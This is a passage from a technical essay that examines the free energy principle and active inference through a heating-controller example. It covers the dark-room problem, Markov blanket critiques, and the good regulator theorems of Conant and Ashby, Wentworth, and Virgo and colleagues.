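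Baltieri and colleagues attribute these predictions to the observer. The noise terms stand for an observer's uncertainty, and the observer also assumes a very fast return to the target. They say that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be "a category mistake", like saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before applying the right force. They still recommend active inference as a mathematical language that connects control theory, cybernetics and neuroscience.

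Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree about the governor but distinguish being a model from having one. To an observer, the governor is a model of its environment, but it has no model that it uses to make inferences. They think that brains may well have such models, and that the difference is one of degree.

### A prior that does not learn

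Statisticians normally update a prior as data come in, but the heating controller's prior must not adapt to the readings in this way. If the heater broke and the readings stayed at 12 °C for a month, a sensible forecaster would start to expect 12 °C. If the controller's prior did the same, the controller would keep the room at 12 °C even after the heater was repaired.

The prior in a model of a regulator therefore describes what the system brings about. *Inference to the Best Prediction* expresses a similar idea in terms of prediction, where the "best" predictions are those that make control possible. It sounds odd to say "the controller predicts 20 °C" when the room is at 12 °C and the heater is broken, because the controller's target is still 20 °C but any reasonable forecast has changed.

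When regulation succeeds, the two meanings are easy to confuse because the readings cluster around 20 °C, which makes the prior's mean a good forecast too. *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want*, a forum post, defends talk of prediction for this reason and calls such a prior a "well-calibrated self-fulfilling prophecy". However, the prior's variance may be poorly calibrated even when its mean is accurate. Under N(20, 2), about a third of the readings should be more than 1.4 °C from 20 °C, whereas a good controller may keep nearly all of them within half a degree.

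The notation makes the confusion worse. Champion and colleagues point out that papers on active inference use the same symbol for the distribution of observations an agent prefers and the distribution its model predicts. The two usually differ, and the preferences usually stay constant while the agent runs.

### The dark room

If living things keep surprisal low, why don't they find a dark, silent room where nothing happens and stay there? Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this "dark-room problem" in 2012, as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

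The usual reply is that the question confuses two meanings of surprise. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an agent's states are in general from how surprising they are under a particular generative model. For example, a sensor in an unheated cellar might read 5 °C all year round. These readings are predictable, but under N(20, 2) each has a surprisal of about 57.5, compared with 1.27 for a reading of 20 °C, so a controller that lowers surprisal will heat the cellar. Similarly, a person's prior may give a low probability to sitting in the dark for days, though *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat's prior might not.

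This reply is mathematically correct, but it needs a prior that does not simply adapt to whatever is predictable. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent that takes its preferences from its learned model of the world and seeks the transitions that are most certain under that model. Such an agent would stay in the dark room. The paper avoids this by adjusting a scaling parameter so that the agent favours actions that should improve its model.

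Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), accept that the usual reply gets the agent out of the room. They criticise predictive processing, the theory that the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction errors. They argue that hunger doesn't explain why the agent leaves, because hunger in an empty room is highly predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who wrote that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". The theory can explain why the agent leaves only if the agent predicts that it will not stay.

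This kind of explanation fits any behaviour too easily. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and they give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed to things that people do without any reward, such as talking to themselves, behaviourists answered that these activities are self-reinforcing. Chomsky replied that the word "reinforcement" then explained nothing. Sun and Firestone think that explanation by self-prediction is likewise either false or trivially true.

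Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer by explaining where such predictions come from. Some predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth, while others gain precision through habit or through learning from parents and peers. This is an improvement because researchers can investigate which predictions are innate and how people learn the rest.

Sun and Firestone challenge the theory in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a thermostat and a drip keep the occupant's body in perfect condition, and they doubt that many people would want to stay there. Adding more priors could explain why people leave, but what counts as an optimistic prediction depends on what someone wants, so the theory would then rely on the desires it set out to replace.

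They also point out that people often try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may take less cash or ask a friend to keep watch. If predictions work as targets, the expectation should make the person drink more. The broken heater raises the same difficulty. A system that can both forecast 12 °C and aim for 20 °C needs two separate quantities, whatever we call them.

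Another reply to the dark-room problem appeals to curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that minimising prediction error over the long term favours exploration, so an agent would leave the room to learn more. Friston and colleagues use a dark room as an example of a place where observations carry no precise information about their causes, which increases expected free energy. This reply does not depend entirely on a preference for well-lit rooms, but it does rely on expected free energy, which favours exploration in a way that does not follow from minimising F alone. Sun and Firestone add that the reply leaves the time span vague and fits poorly with a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime.

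For the heating controller, the usual reply puts nearly all the content into the prior. The target of 20 °C came from the cost, and lowering F by acting was the same as lowering the cost. If an observer chooses the prior after watching what a system does, "it minimises free energy" adds little to a description of where the system ends up. A prior chosen in advance does yield predictions, for instance that the heater will work harder when someone opens a window, but "its set point is 20 °C" yields the same prediction more simply.

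We have more reason to accept the model when its other parts also lead to testable predictions. Suppose v2 represents the reliability of the sensor. If we replace the sensor with a noisier one, so that v2 should rise from 1 to 3 while k stays at 1, the controller should respond less strongly. At a reading of 16 °C, it should raise the power by 1 unit per minute instead of 2. A plain integral controller would still raise it by 2, because its gain is fixed. Seth and colleagues propose this kind of test for whether a system has a model. They ask whether the hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions that nobody would have made without it.

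## From persistence to apparent inference: the free energy principle's argument

In the examples so far, someone chose the generative model, usually by turning a cost into a probability. In the free energy principle, the probabilities instead come from the long-run behaviour of a system that already persists. The principle then implies that the system's internal states change as if they were inferring what lies outside it.

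Friston and his co-workers have revised this argument several times since 2013. A compact recent version comes from Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*. It has seven steps:

1. The system changes under a steady flow plus random noise.
2. Its states settle into a steady-state density p, which gives the long-run probability of each state.
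3. The states divide into external states x, blanket states b and internal states μ.
4. Given the blanket states, the external and internal states are statistically independent.
5. A function σ, the synchronisation map, converts the most likely internal state into the most likely external state, and so into a belief q about the external states.
6. Apart from the noise, the internal states move down the slope of surprisal.
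7. The divergence of q from the posterior is zero, so F equals surprisal and the internal states also move down the slope of F.

The external states are the hidden states of the earlier examples. The blanket states include the sensors and anything the system acts through, such as a heater.

### Steady states and surprisal

Take the temperature reading y by itself. Suppose it drifts towards 20 °C at a rate of half the gap per minute, while noise pushes it around:

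dy/dt = −(y − 20)/2 + noise

If the noise adds a variance of 2 per minute, the readings eventually follow N(20, 2). This is their steady-state density, the distribution that stays the same while individual readings keep changing. The heating model gave the same distribution, so surprisal is again (y − 20)²/4 plus a constant. Its slope is (y − 20)/2, and the drift equals the negative of that slope.

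The match is no accident. Noise constantly spreads the readings out, and their distribution can stay the same only if the drift brings them back at a matching rate. With several variables, the flow can also have a circulating part, which moves the system around without changing its surprisal. The literature calls this solenoidal flow. A heating system may circulate in this way: a low reading raises the power, the room overshoots, the power drops and the room cools again. The general formula is:

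flow = −Γ∇S + Q∇S

Here S is surprisal, ∇S is its slope with respect to every variable, Γ is the strength of the noise and Q describes the circulation. (If Γ or Q varies from state to state, the formula needs a correction term.)

Noise pushes surprisal back up even as the system moves down its slope, so surprisal doesn't keep falling. Its average stays at about 1.77 nats for readings that follow N(20, 2).

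The steady-state density also describes whatever the system does, whether or not anyone wants it. If the heater fails and the readings settle around 12 °C, 12 °C becomes the least surprising reading. A free energy built from this density therefore does not specify a good set, and it cannot be used to distinguish a working controller from a broken one.

One of the equations in the 2025 paper has the wrong sign. Ramstead and colleagues print the flow of the internal states as −∇ ln p(μ, b), which points up the slope of surprisal. Their next equation replaces this with −∇F, which points down that slope if F equals surprisal, so the minus sign in the first equation should be a plus. With the printed sign, a reading of 16 °C would fall by 2 °C per minute instead of rising at that rate.

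The same equation omits the time step dt. If its noise term is standard Brownian motion, it also needs a factor of √2. Without that factor, the readings would settle into N(20, 1). The 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues has the right signs and noise, so these slips do not affect the argument.

### A blanket around the circuit

To see how the remaining steps work, add the room and the inside of the circuit. Let μ be some quantity in the circuit, such as a voltage, expressed in degrees so that we can compare it with temperatures. Measure everything as a deviation from 20 °C, and suppose that:

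- room: dx/dt = y − 2x + noise
- reading: dy/dt = x + μ − 1.5y + noise
- circuit: dμ/dt = y − 2μ + noise

Each noise term again adds a variance of 2 per minute. The reading is the only blanket state, and it serves as both sensor and actuator. The surprisal of the three variables together is:

S = x² + μ² + 0.75y² − xy − μy + constant

No term multiplies x by μ. For normal distributions, this means that x and μ are independent given y, so the reading is a Markov blanket. When we don't know the reading, the room and the circuit have a correlation of 0.5. Once we know that the reading is 16 °C, the room is probably near 18 °C, and looking inside the circuit tells us nothing more about the room's temperature.

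For the room and the reading, this density is exactly the heating model, with prior N(20, 1) and likelihood N(x, 1). This time the model follows from the three equations, so nobody had to choose it. However, it describes a controller that nobody would install, since a high reading makes the room warmer. The example works because the influences are symmetric, with the reading affecting the room just as strongly as the room affects the reading.

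### Sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket

Friston's 2013 version began with sparse coupling rather than statistical independence. Sparse coupling here means that the inside and the outside influence each other only through the blanket states. A later version claimed that the blanket condition follows from sparse coupling, but Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither condition implies the other.

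Their counterexample has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. The external and internal variables do not directly influence each other, yet their correlation given the other two is about 0.15.

Memory is one reason this happens. Suppose a room's temperature varies over about ten minutes, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The sensor adds noise of the same size that varies over a few seconds, and the circuit stores a running average of roughly the last minute of readings. The room affects the circuit only through the sensor, so the coupling is sparse. Estimating the room's temperature from the present reading alone leaves an uncertainty of about 0.71 °C (one standard deviation). Using the stored average as well can reduce this to about 0.43 °C.

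The room and the circuit are not independent given the present reading, because the circuit retains information from earlier readings. This is awkward for the principle, since keeping such a record is a sensible way to estimate the room's temperature but breaks the condition that is supposed to make the circuit look like an estimator.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, conceded that neither condition implies the other. They said the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, and acknowledged that early formulations had not made this explicit. They also worked out restrictions on the flow that are sufficient for a blanket. Their reply repairs the logic but narrows the claim, because a system can persist, with sparse coupling between inside and outside, and still fall outside the principle.

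The 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues restores the link by redefining sparse coupling. In their equations, the influence of one variable on another is a sum of terms. They count the coupling as sparse only if every term is zero, and they set aside as edge cases any systems in which nonzero terms cancel. A blanket follows from this definition. But nonzero terms also cancel in the running-average circuit, which is not a contrived example.

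### How many systems qualify

If cancellation were rare, the new definition would cost little. Aguilera and colleagues tested this in the simplest systems that can have the required kind of dynamics:

dz/dt = (C − I)(z − ρ) + noise

The list z contains all the external, sensory, active and internal variables. Left alone, each variable returns to its resting value in ρ at a rate of 1. The noise is equally strong everywhere. The matrix C contains the variables' influences on one another, which Aguilera and colleagues assumed to be weak. They chose linear systems because one can calculate their steady states and expand them in powers of C. They also argued that if the principle's conditions fail in these systems, they are unlikely to hold in more complicated ones, whose parts depend more deeply on one another.

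They imposed sparse coupling and asked how often a Markov blanket appears. If one keeps only terms proportional to C, it always does. At the next order, a dependence between inside and outside generally remains. With one variable in each group, the correlation left over after fixing the blanket states is approximately:

(C_xs · C_μs + C_xa · C_μa)/4

C_xs is the influence of the sensory variable s on the external variable x. The other symbols follow the same pattern, with a for the active variable. The blanket fails when a blanket variable influences both sides, unless the two products happen to cancel.

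Even when this leftover is small, it can be a large share of the overall correlation between inside and outside. If every permitted influence between groups is 0.1, the leftover is 0.005 and the overall correlation is about 0.015, so a third of the correlation remains after we fix the blanket states.

Some arrangements avoid the problem when the influences are weak. One is a one-way loop, in which influence passes from the outside to the sensors, then to the inside, then to the active states, and back to the outside. Stronger influences generally break the blanket again, unless they are perfectly symmetric.

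The condition on circulating flow is stricter. If the flow circulates between internal and other states, the motion of the internal states depends on more than the slope of surprisal in their own direction. The derivation therefore assumes no such circulation between the four groups. Aguilera and colleagues found that, for weak influences, the circulation between two variables is proportional to the difference between their influences on each other, so it disappears only when the two influences are equal.

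Under sparse coupling, internal states do not directly influence sensory states. Because influences must be equal in both directions, sensory states cannot directly influence internal states either. Likewise, active states cannot directly influence external states. The only remaining arrangement is a chain that links external, sensory, active and internal states in that order. Biehl and colleagues derived a similar chain and questioned whether its sensory and active states should be called sensory and active.

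With one variable in each group, the chain also rules out ordinary negative feedback. If a warm room raises the reading, then a higher reading must warm the room further, as in the three-variable example above, whereas a useful controller would cool it. Larger groups are less constrained, because the variables within a group may still influence one another unequally. But Aguilera and colleagues point out that living things depend on asymmetries between inside and outside, for instance in how they exchange matter and energy with their surroundings.

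Friston, Da Costa and Parr think the chain may be common where influences have a short range. In a simple cell, the membrane could supply the sensory states and the filaments beneath it the active states. They also allow a looser condition, under which the flow may circulate between internal and active states, as in the rhythm of breathing, or between external and sensory states, as in a vibrating eardrum. But it still rules out circulation between active and external states, and between sensory and internal states. For weak influences, this again removes the direct effects of active states on external states and of sensory states on internal states.

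Another reply loosens the definition of a Markov blanket. Raja and colleagues had argued that the principle cannot cover some interesting systems because they have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) disputes this by citing a result that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables in a system grows, provided that "soft" blankets count. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a strict blanket, and it is zero when the blanket is strict.

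Soft blankets would let the principle apply to many more systems, but later steps would hold only approximately, and someone would have to decide how large an index is acceptable. The result also concerns large systems, so it does not cover the small ones that Aguilera and colleagues studied. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues the opposite, using two standard models of nonequilibrium systems.

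None of these objections affects a controller that an engineer has designed to minimise F, and Biehl and colleagues say explicitly that their critique does not apply to such models. The dispute is about whether F minimisation emerges from the dynamics of a system that nobody designed for it.

### From internal states to beliefs

In the three-variable example, the most likely values for the room and the circuit are equal for any given reading, and lie halfway between 20 °C and that reading. For a reading of 16 °C, both are 18 °C. The synchronisation map σ therefore converts an internal value of 18 °C into a belief centred on a room temperature of 18 °C. If we also use the posterior's variance, the belief is N(18, 0.5).

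Friston, Da Costa and Parr illustrate the map with a mercury thermometer. The surrounding temperature is the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is the sensory state, the volume of the mercury is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Given the temperature and volume of the mercury, there is an expected height and a distribution of likely surrounding temperatures, and the map connects the two.

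Ramstead and colleagues hold that the map σ exists whenever there is a Markov blanket. Aguilera and colleagues found that in linear systems neither the map nor the blanket guarantees the other.

Suppose a circuit has two sensors, one in the kitchen and one in the bedroom, and its only internal state follows their average. Readings of 16 °C in the kitchen and 24 °C in the bedroom lead to the same internal state as the reverse, but the most likely kitchen temperature differs, so no function can recover it from the average. In their 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues deal with this by restricting the straightforward use of the principle to "large particles", which have more internal states, and more active states, than sensory states.

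Another difficulty is whose belief q is. In the 2013 version, q depended on the actual internal state, but in later versions it depends on the most likely internal state given the blanket states. In the example, q stays at N(18, 0.5) as long as the reading is 16 °C, even though the actual internal state is more than 1 °C from its most likely value about one time in six.

This change matters because one can work out the most likely internal state from the blanket states alone. Biehl and colleagues therefore doubt that the internal states encode the belief, since the blanket states could equally be said to encode it. In the example, anyone with the steady-state density can calculate the "circuit's belief" from the reading without opening the circuit. Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept that the inference appears only on average. They compare this to neuroscience experiments in which researchers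 average many brain responses to the same stimulus. But such averaging assumes that individual responses carry a signal about the stimulus, and the mathematics of the later versions does not show that individual internal states carry any information that the blanket lacks.

### The step from surprisal to F

The steps so far describe motion down the slope of surprisal. To bring in free energy, Ramstead and colleagues write:

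F(μ, b) = D(q ‖ p(x | b)) − ln p(μ, b)

The surprisal here is the joint surprisal of the internal and blanket states. The argument replaces its slope with the slope of F, which is valid only if the divergence has zero slope.

In the three-variable example, suppose that q follows the actual internal state, so that q = N(μ, 0.5) with μ still measured from 20 °C. The divergence is then (μ − y/2)². The part of the surprisal that depends on μ is also (μ − y/2)², so F is twice as steep as surprisal in that direction. If the circuit followed the slope of F, its equation would be:

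dμ/dt = 2(y − 2μ) + noise

This circuit responds twice as fast as the original. Ramstead and colleagues say the two flows are equivalent near the mode, the most likely internal state. Here they differ by a factor of two, however close the state is to the mode.

In this example, another q that also depends only on the actual internal state could leave the circuit's equation unchanged, but only if its mean never moves. A belief fixed at N(20, 0.5) adds no slope in the direction of μ, but it also does not change with the sensor reading. Its divergence from the posterior is 4 nats at a reading of 16 °C and 25 nats at 10 °C.

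Biehl and colleagues found the same problem in the general case. According to the free energy lemma in the 2013 paper, a suitable q always exists. The lemma is false if q may depend only on the internal states, and trivially true if q may also depend on the blanket states, because one can then set q equal to the posterior. Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that Biehl and colleagues had overlooked the use of the most likely internal state in their counterexamples, but admitted that the 2013 paper had not specified this. Biehl and colleagues regard the later version as a different proposal, to which their counterexamples do not apply.

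The 2025 version takes the trivial route openly. It stipulates that the divergence is zero, on the grounds that it is a tautology that q should equal the posterior. F then equals surprisal at every value of μ and b, and the slopes are identical:

- before: dμ/dt = −(slope of surprisal) + noise
- after: dμ/dt = −(slope of F) + noise

For the example, both lines mean dμ/dt = y − 2μ + noise. The substitution renames a quantity and gives no new prediction about how the circuit moves. Ramstead and colleagues themselves call the move "seemingly vacuous", though they add that it opens up interesting interpretations. They also note that one can describe the motion as a flow down surprisal without the free energy principle. Their version adds the reading of q as a belief about the external states, which leaves open whether a derived F explains anything.

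Friston, Da Costa and Parr also allow the divergence to be any constant, not just zero, because only slopes affect the motion. They say we can read the motion as exact Bayesian inference if the divergence is zero. If we instead choose a particular form for q, such as a normal distribution, we can read it as approximate inference, provided the divergence is roughly constant. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this.

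The alternative allows some poor beliefs. Suppose q is the posterior shifted upwards by 3 °C, so that at a reading of 16 °C, q places the room temperature near 21 °C. The divergence is then 9 nats at every reading, and the equation of motion is unchanged. Biehl and colleagues proved that the divergence can be arbitrarily large. Friston, Da Costa and Parr reply that variational inference never needed an upper limit on it. This is correct as far as the motion is concerned, but a q that stays 9 nats from the posterior is no use as an approximation to it.

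### The average flow and the changing average

Aguilera and colleagues also question what the flow down F tells us about behaviour, even in systems that meet all the earlier conditions. Two quantities are easy to confuse here:

- the average flow: how fast the room temperature changes, averaged over all the occasions on which the reading has a given value
- the rate of change of the average: how fast our best estimate of the room temperature changes as the reading itself moves

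The derivation connects the average flow to the slope of F. Some versions of the argument then treat the average flow as the same as the change in the most likely states over time, and so conclude that those states follow the slope.

They differ even in the three-variable example. When the reading is 16 °C, the most likely room temperature is 18 °C. The room's average flow there is zero because the influence of the reading balances the room's own decay. But the reading rises by 2 °C per minute on average, so the most likely room temperature rises by 1 °C per minute. Similarly, the slope of surprisal is zero at the circuit's most likely internal state, so all the movement of the "belief" comes from the movement of the reading.

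The two quantities can even point in opposite directions. Aguilera and colleagues give a system with one external variable x and one blanket variable b:

- dx/dt = −x + 1.2b + noise
- db/dt = −x − b + noise

The system spirals in towards zero. When b is 1, the most likely value of x is about 0.05. The average flow of x is about +1.15, away from zero, but the most likely value moves towards zero at an average rate of about −0.05. Anyone who relied on the average flow would wrongly conclude that the system was moving away from zero.

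In weakly coupled systems, Aguilera and colleagues found that the two quantities match only if there is no noise and the system observes its surroundings without affecting them. They simulated a system with two external variables, two internal ones, one sensor, one active state and random influences of ±0.1, and compared the true path of the most likely external state with the path that follows the average flow. The second path accumulated random errors and quickly drifted away from the first. It still drifted away when they cut the noise to a hundredth of its original size and removed the system's influence on its surroundings.

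Aguilera and colleagues argue that even the weaker claim that the system minimises F on average would require a new map, because σ connects most likely states and generally does not connect average flows. Even with such a map, the average flow would not be a good guide to what the system does. What the system does next depends on the history that brought it to its current blanket state, and fixing that state while averaging over everything else discards this history.

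Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding flows under the free energy principle*, accepts this mathematics but denies that it is fatal to the principle. On average, a linear system settles to a fixed point. Its most likely state then stops moving and has nothing to track, so applying the principle reveals little of interest. Sakthivadivel expects the principle to be more informative about nonlinear or chaotic systems, and adds that a few simulated paths are not representative of what the principle describes.

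The reply is fair as a proposal about where to look next, but it concedes a lot, because most of the regulators considered so far are linear, including the heating controller with integral control and the PID controller. It also doesn't show that the average flow describes any class of nonlinear systems. Showing that would take a calculation like the one Aguilera and colleagues carried out for linear systems, and they expect stronger and nonlinear influences to make matters worse.

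### Paths instead of states

Sakthivadivel mainly suggests replacing probabilities of states with probabilities of paths, meaning whole histories of the system. The method, known as maximum calibre, starts from an average path and finds the distribution over paths that agrees with it and assumes as little else as possible. Sakthivadivel conjectures that one can read the resulting motion as a sequence of beliefs about where the most likely state will be next.

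The 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues proves the independence part. Given the initial states and the complete path of the blanket states, the paths of the inside and the outside are independent if the two never influence each other directly and no blanket state responds directly to both. The proof does not require a steady state or restrict circulating flow.

This answers several of the objections. The running-average circuit qualifies because the stored average adds no information about the room once we know every past reading. Asymmetric influences are allowed, so ordinary negative feedback is too. A system that ages or grows can also qualify, since its statistics are allowed to change over time.

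However, a system can have one kind of blanket without the other. The three-variable example has a blanket for states but not for paths, because its reading responds to both the room and the circuit. The reading's path therefore carries information about their sum, so if we also learn that the circuit was high, we should conclude that the room was probably lower.

The path-based condition is also less informative. If two things affect each other only through a channel, and we know everything that passed through it, observing one should add no information about the other. Friston and colleagues treat this absence of direct influence as necessary and sufficient for something to exist as a distinct thing. The proof takes the initial states as known. To justify independence at the start, the 2022 paper relies again on the steady-state blanket and its restrictions on circulating flow.

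Independence does not make the circuit a good estimator either. In the running-average example, a one-minute average is close to the best use of the readings. A ten-minute average satisfies the path-based condition equally well, but together with the present reading it leaves an uncertainty of about 0.59 °C instead of 0.43 °C. A circuit with its sensor wire cut also satisfies the condition. To say that any of these circuits has the right belief about the room, we would still need a map from its internal path to the posterior and a reason to think the map gives the right answer.

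## Belief attributions that fit a regulator's dynamics

One can also start with a map that assigns a belief to each of a system's internal states. Given the system's moment-to-moment dynamics, one then checks whether the beliefs change as they should whenever the states change. The check is exact and requires neither a steady state nor a Markov blanket. For regulators, it leads to a new version of the old cybernetic claim that anything good at regulating a system must model that system.

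### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to show that regulation requires modelling. They hoped to base a "theoretical neurology" on the result. A brain is a regulator because it keeps its owner alive, so by their result it would have to model its surroundings.

In their setup, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, meaning that they vary as little as they can.

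Suppose the weather is freezing half the time and mild half the time. In freezing weather, full power brings a room to 20 °C and half power brings it to 17 °C. In mild weather, half power brings it to 20 °C. If a controller uses half power on mild days and tosses a coin to choose between full and half power on freezing days, the room is at 20 °C three-quarters of the time and 17 °C otherwise, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.56 nats. If the controller always uses full power on freezing days instead, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero.

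The proof generalises this example. If a regulator produces different outcomes in the same system state, it can lower the entropy by always choosing whichever is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each system state. It may still pick at random among several actions that lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Without this randomness, the action is a function of the system's state, such as full power when it is freezing and half power when it is mild. They call a regulator of this kind a model.

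This is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these needlessly complex. An action can also be a function of the state without carrying any information about it, because the function can be constant. If half power gave 20 °C in both kinds of weather, a heater stuck at half power would be optimal and would count as a model of the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2024 explainer, makes the same objection. It also repeats an example of a thermostat that keeps entropy very low by reliably holding a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C), a temperature nobody would want.

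Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also points out that Conant and Ashby's proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. They begin with a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but in the proof it chooses its action directly from that state, which a controller with an imperfect sensor cannot know exactly.

### When a regulator has to store a posterior

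Wentworth also proves a stronger result, which does concern what a regulator stores. It requires four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator must keep a record of the first stage until the second.
3. The record contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
4. The second stage can pose many different decision problems, so that any two different posteriors call for different choices in at least one of them.

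Suppose a controller takes evening readings that help predict whether a pipe will freeze. It stores a note based on the readings, then discards them. Later it receives the price of heating for the night and either turns the heating on or leaves it off. A burst pipe costs €1,000, so heating is worthwhile if its price is below €1,000 times the probability of freezing.

If the price is always €100, the note only has to record whether the probability is above 10%. But if the price can be anything between €0 and €1,000, any two different probabilities call for different decisions at some price. The note must then record the exact probability, and Wentworth's third condition rules out recording anything more. The note can use any code that corresponds one-to-one with the posterior.

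The conditions are demanding, and the plain heating circuit does not meet them, because it always faces the same decision and so has no use for a stored posterior. Wentworth was unsure whether the original theorem extends to regulators with imperfect knowledge when the aim is low entropy rather than high expected utility. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case.

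### Interpretation maps

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, interpret a machine as a Bayesian reasoner without asking whether it is good at anything. A machine here is anything whose internal state changes in response to observations. The observer interpreting it supplies a model of the hidden states and the observations they produce, along with an interpretation map, which assigns a belief about the hidden states to each internal state of the machine.

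The belief assigned to the next internal state must be the Bayesian update of the belief assigned to the present one. Write b(x | c) for the probability of hidden state x according to the belief assigned to internal state c. If an observation y can take the machine from c to c′, the condition for a hidden state that stays fixed is:

b(x | c′) = p(y | x) b(x | c) / p(y | c)

Here p(y | c) is the probability of the observation averaged over the belief at c. If the hidden state changes over time, the update must also account for the expected change. Statisticians call this version Bayesian filtering.

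One of the paper's examples is a counter. Suppose it goes up by one after each "warm" reading and down by one after each "cool" reading, and that the hidden state is the kind of room it is in. In a sunny room 75% of readings are warm, and in a shady room 25% are. If the count is n, the probability of a sunny room is:

b(sunny | n) = 1/(1 + 3⁻ⁿ)

The formula printed in the paper swaps the two hypotheses, and its probabilities add up to one half. At a count of 1, the probability is 0.75. After another warm reading, Bayes' theorem gives 0.75 × 0.75 / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9, the value assigned to a count of 2.

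The same counter also fits other models. If 90% of readings are warm in a sunny room and 10% in a shady one, the 3 in the formula becomes a 9:

| Count | Probability of "sunny" (75% and 25%) | Probability of "sunny" (90% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The counter's dynamics give no reason to prefer either column. Virgo and colleagues (2021) note that one might still choose between interpretations by looking at the wider context, such as what a designer intended.

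The dynamics rule out some interpretations. For example, the counter can't support a belief about the exact share of readings that are warm, because it is in the same state after 3 warm readings and 1 cool one as after 300 warm and 298 cool. If every share is equally likely beforehand, the expected share is 67% in the first case and 50% in the second. A machine that keeps separate totals of warm and cool readings can support such a belief.

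Randomness in the machine's own dynamics is a bigger obstacle. The correct posterior depends only on the old belief and the observation, so if the same state and observation can lead to several next states, those states must all carry the same belief. If every state of a finite machine can follow every other under every observation, a consistent attribution must give every state the same belief.

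The same reasoning seems to rule out any informative exact interpretation of the noisy circuit in the three-variable example, because normally distributed noise can move the circuit from any value to any other. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, but the 2021 paper does not give any.

The beliefs do not have to be true, because the condition involves only the machine, the model and the map. The counter has the same interpretation even if its readings come from coin tosses. The condition also allows any next belief after an observation that has probability zero under the model, because Bayes' theorem would then require dividing by zero.

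### A heater with two states

The 2025 good regulator theorem by Virgo and colleagues adds an environment, actions and a goal. It also simplifies the beliefs to sets of possibilities without probabilities. The belief {19} means that the room is at 19 °C, and {18, 19} means that it is at 18 °C or 19 °C.

Consider a controller with two internal states, "heat" and "rest". In each time step, "heat" raises the room's temperature by 1 °C and "rest" lowers it by 1 °C. The sensor then registers "warm" if the new temperature is at least 20 °C and "cool" otherwise. After "warm" the controller goes to "rest", and after "cool" it goes to "heat". The good set contains every combination in which the room is between 18 °C and 21 °C. Four of these combinations develop as follows:

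| Controller | Room | New room temperature | Reading | Next controller state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | 18 °C | 19 °C | cool | heat |
| heat | 19 °C | 20 °C | warm | rest |
| rest | 20 °C | 19 °C | cool | heat |
| rest | 21 °C | 20 °C | warm | rest |

The second and third rows lead to each other. Together they form a regulating set, which is a non-empty collection of joint states inside the good set that the coupled system never leaves. The belief assigned to each controller state is the set of temperatures that occur with it in the regulating set. "Heat" gets the belief {19} and "rest" gets {20}, so on this interpretation the controller is always certain of the temperature.

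All four rows together also form a regulating set. This set gives "heat" the belief {18, 19} and "rest" the belief {20, 21}, so the same controller is always unsure. The largest regulating set adds "heat" at 20 °C and "rest" at 19 °C, which makes the beliefs {18, 19, 20} for "heat" and {19, 20, 21} for "rest".

Such beliefs are consistent if the belief assigned to the next state contains every temperature that the action could lead to from the present belief and that matches the reading. For example, if the controller is in "heat" with the belief {18, 19}, heating would bring the room to 19 °C or 20 °C. If the reading is "cool", only 19 °C matches, and the next state is again "heat", whose belief {18, 19} includes it. If the reading is "warm", only 20 °C matches, and the next state is "rest", whose belief {20, 21} includes it.

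After the "cool" reading, an ideal reasoner would know that the room is at exactly 19 °C, whereas the belief assigned to the controller still includes 18 °C. The 2025 theorem allows this kind of forgetting, but the 2021 condition requires the exact update. Of the three interpretations, only the certain one meets the 2021 condition.

Some attributions fail even the looser test. If we swap the certain beliefs, so that "heat" gets {20} and "rest" gets {19}, heating should bring the room to 21 °C and produce a "warm" reading. The controller then goes to "rest", whose belief doesn't include 21 °C.

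A consistent belief can also be false. If someone starts the controller in "heat" in a room at 18 °C, the certain interpretation assigns it the belief {19}. The "cool" reading that follows is impossible under that belief, so the condition doesn't restrict what comes next. The controller stays in "heat" and the room warms to 19 °C, which makes the belief true.

### The 2025 good regulator theorem

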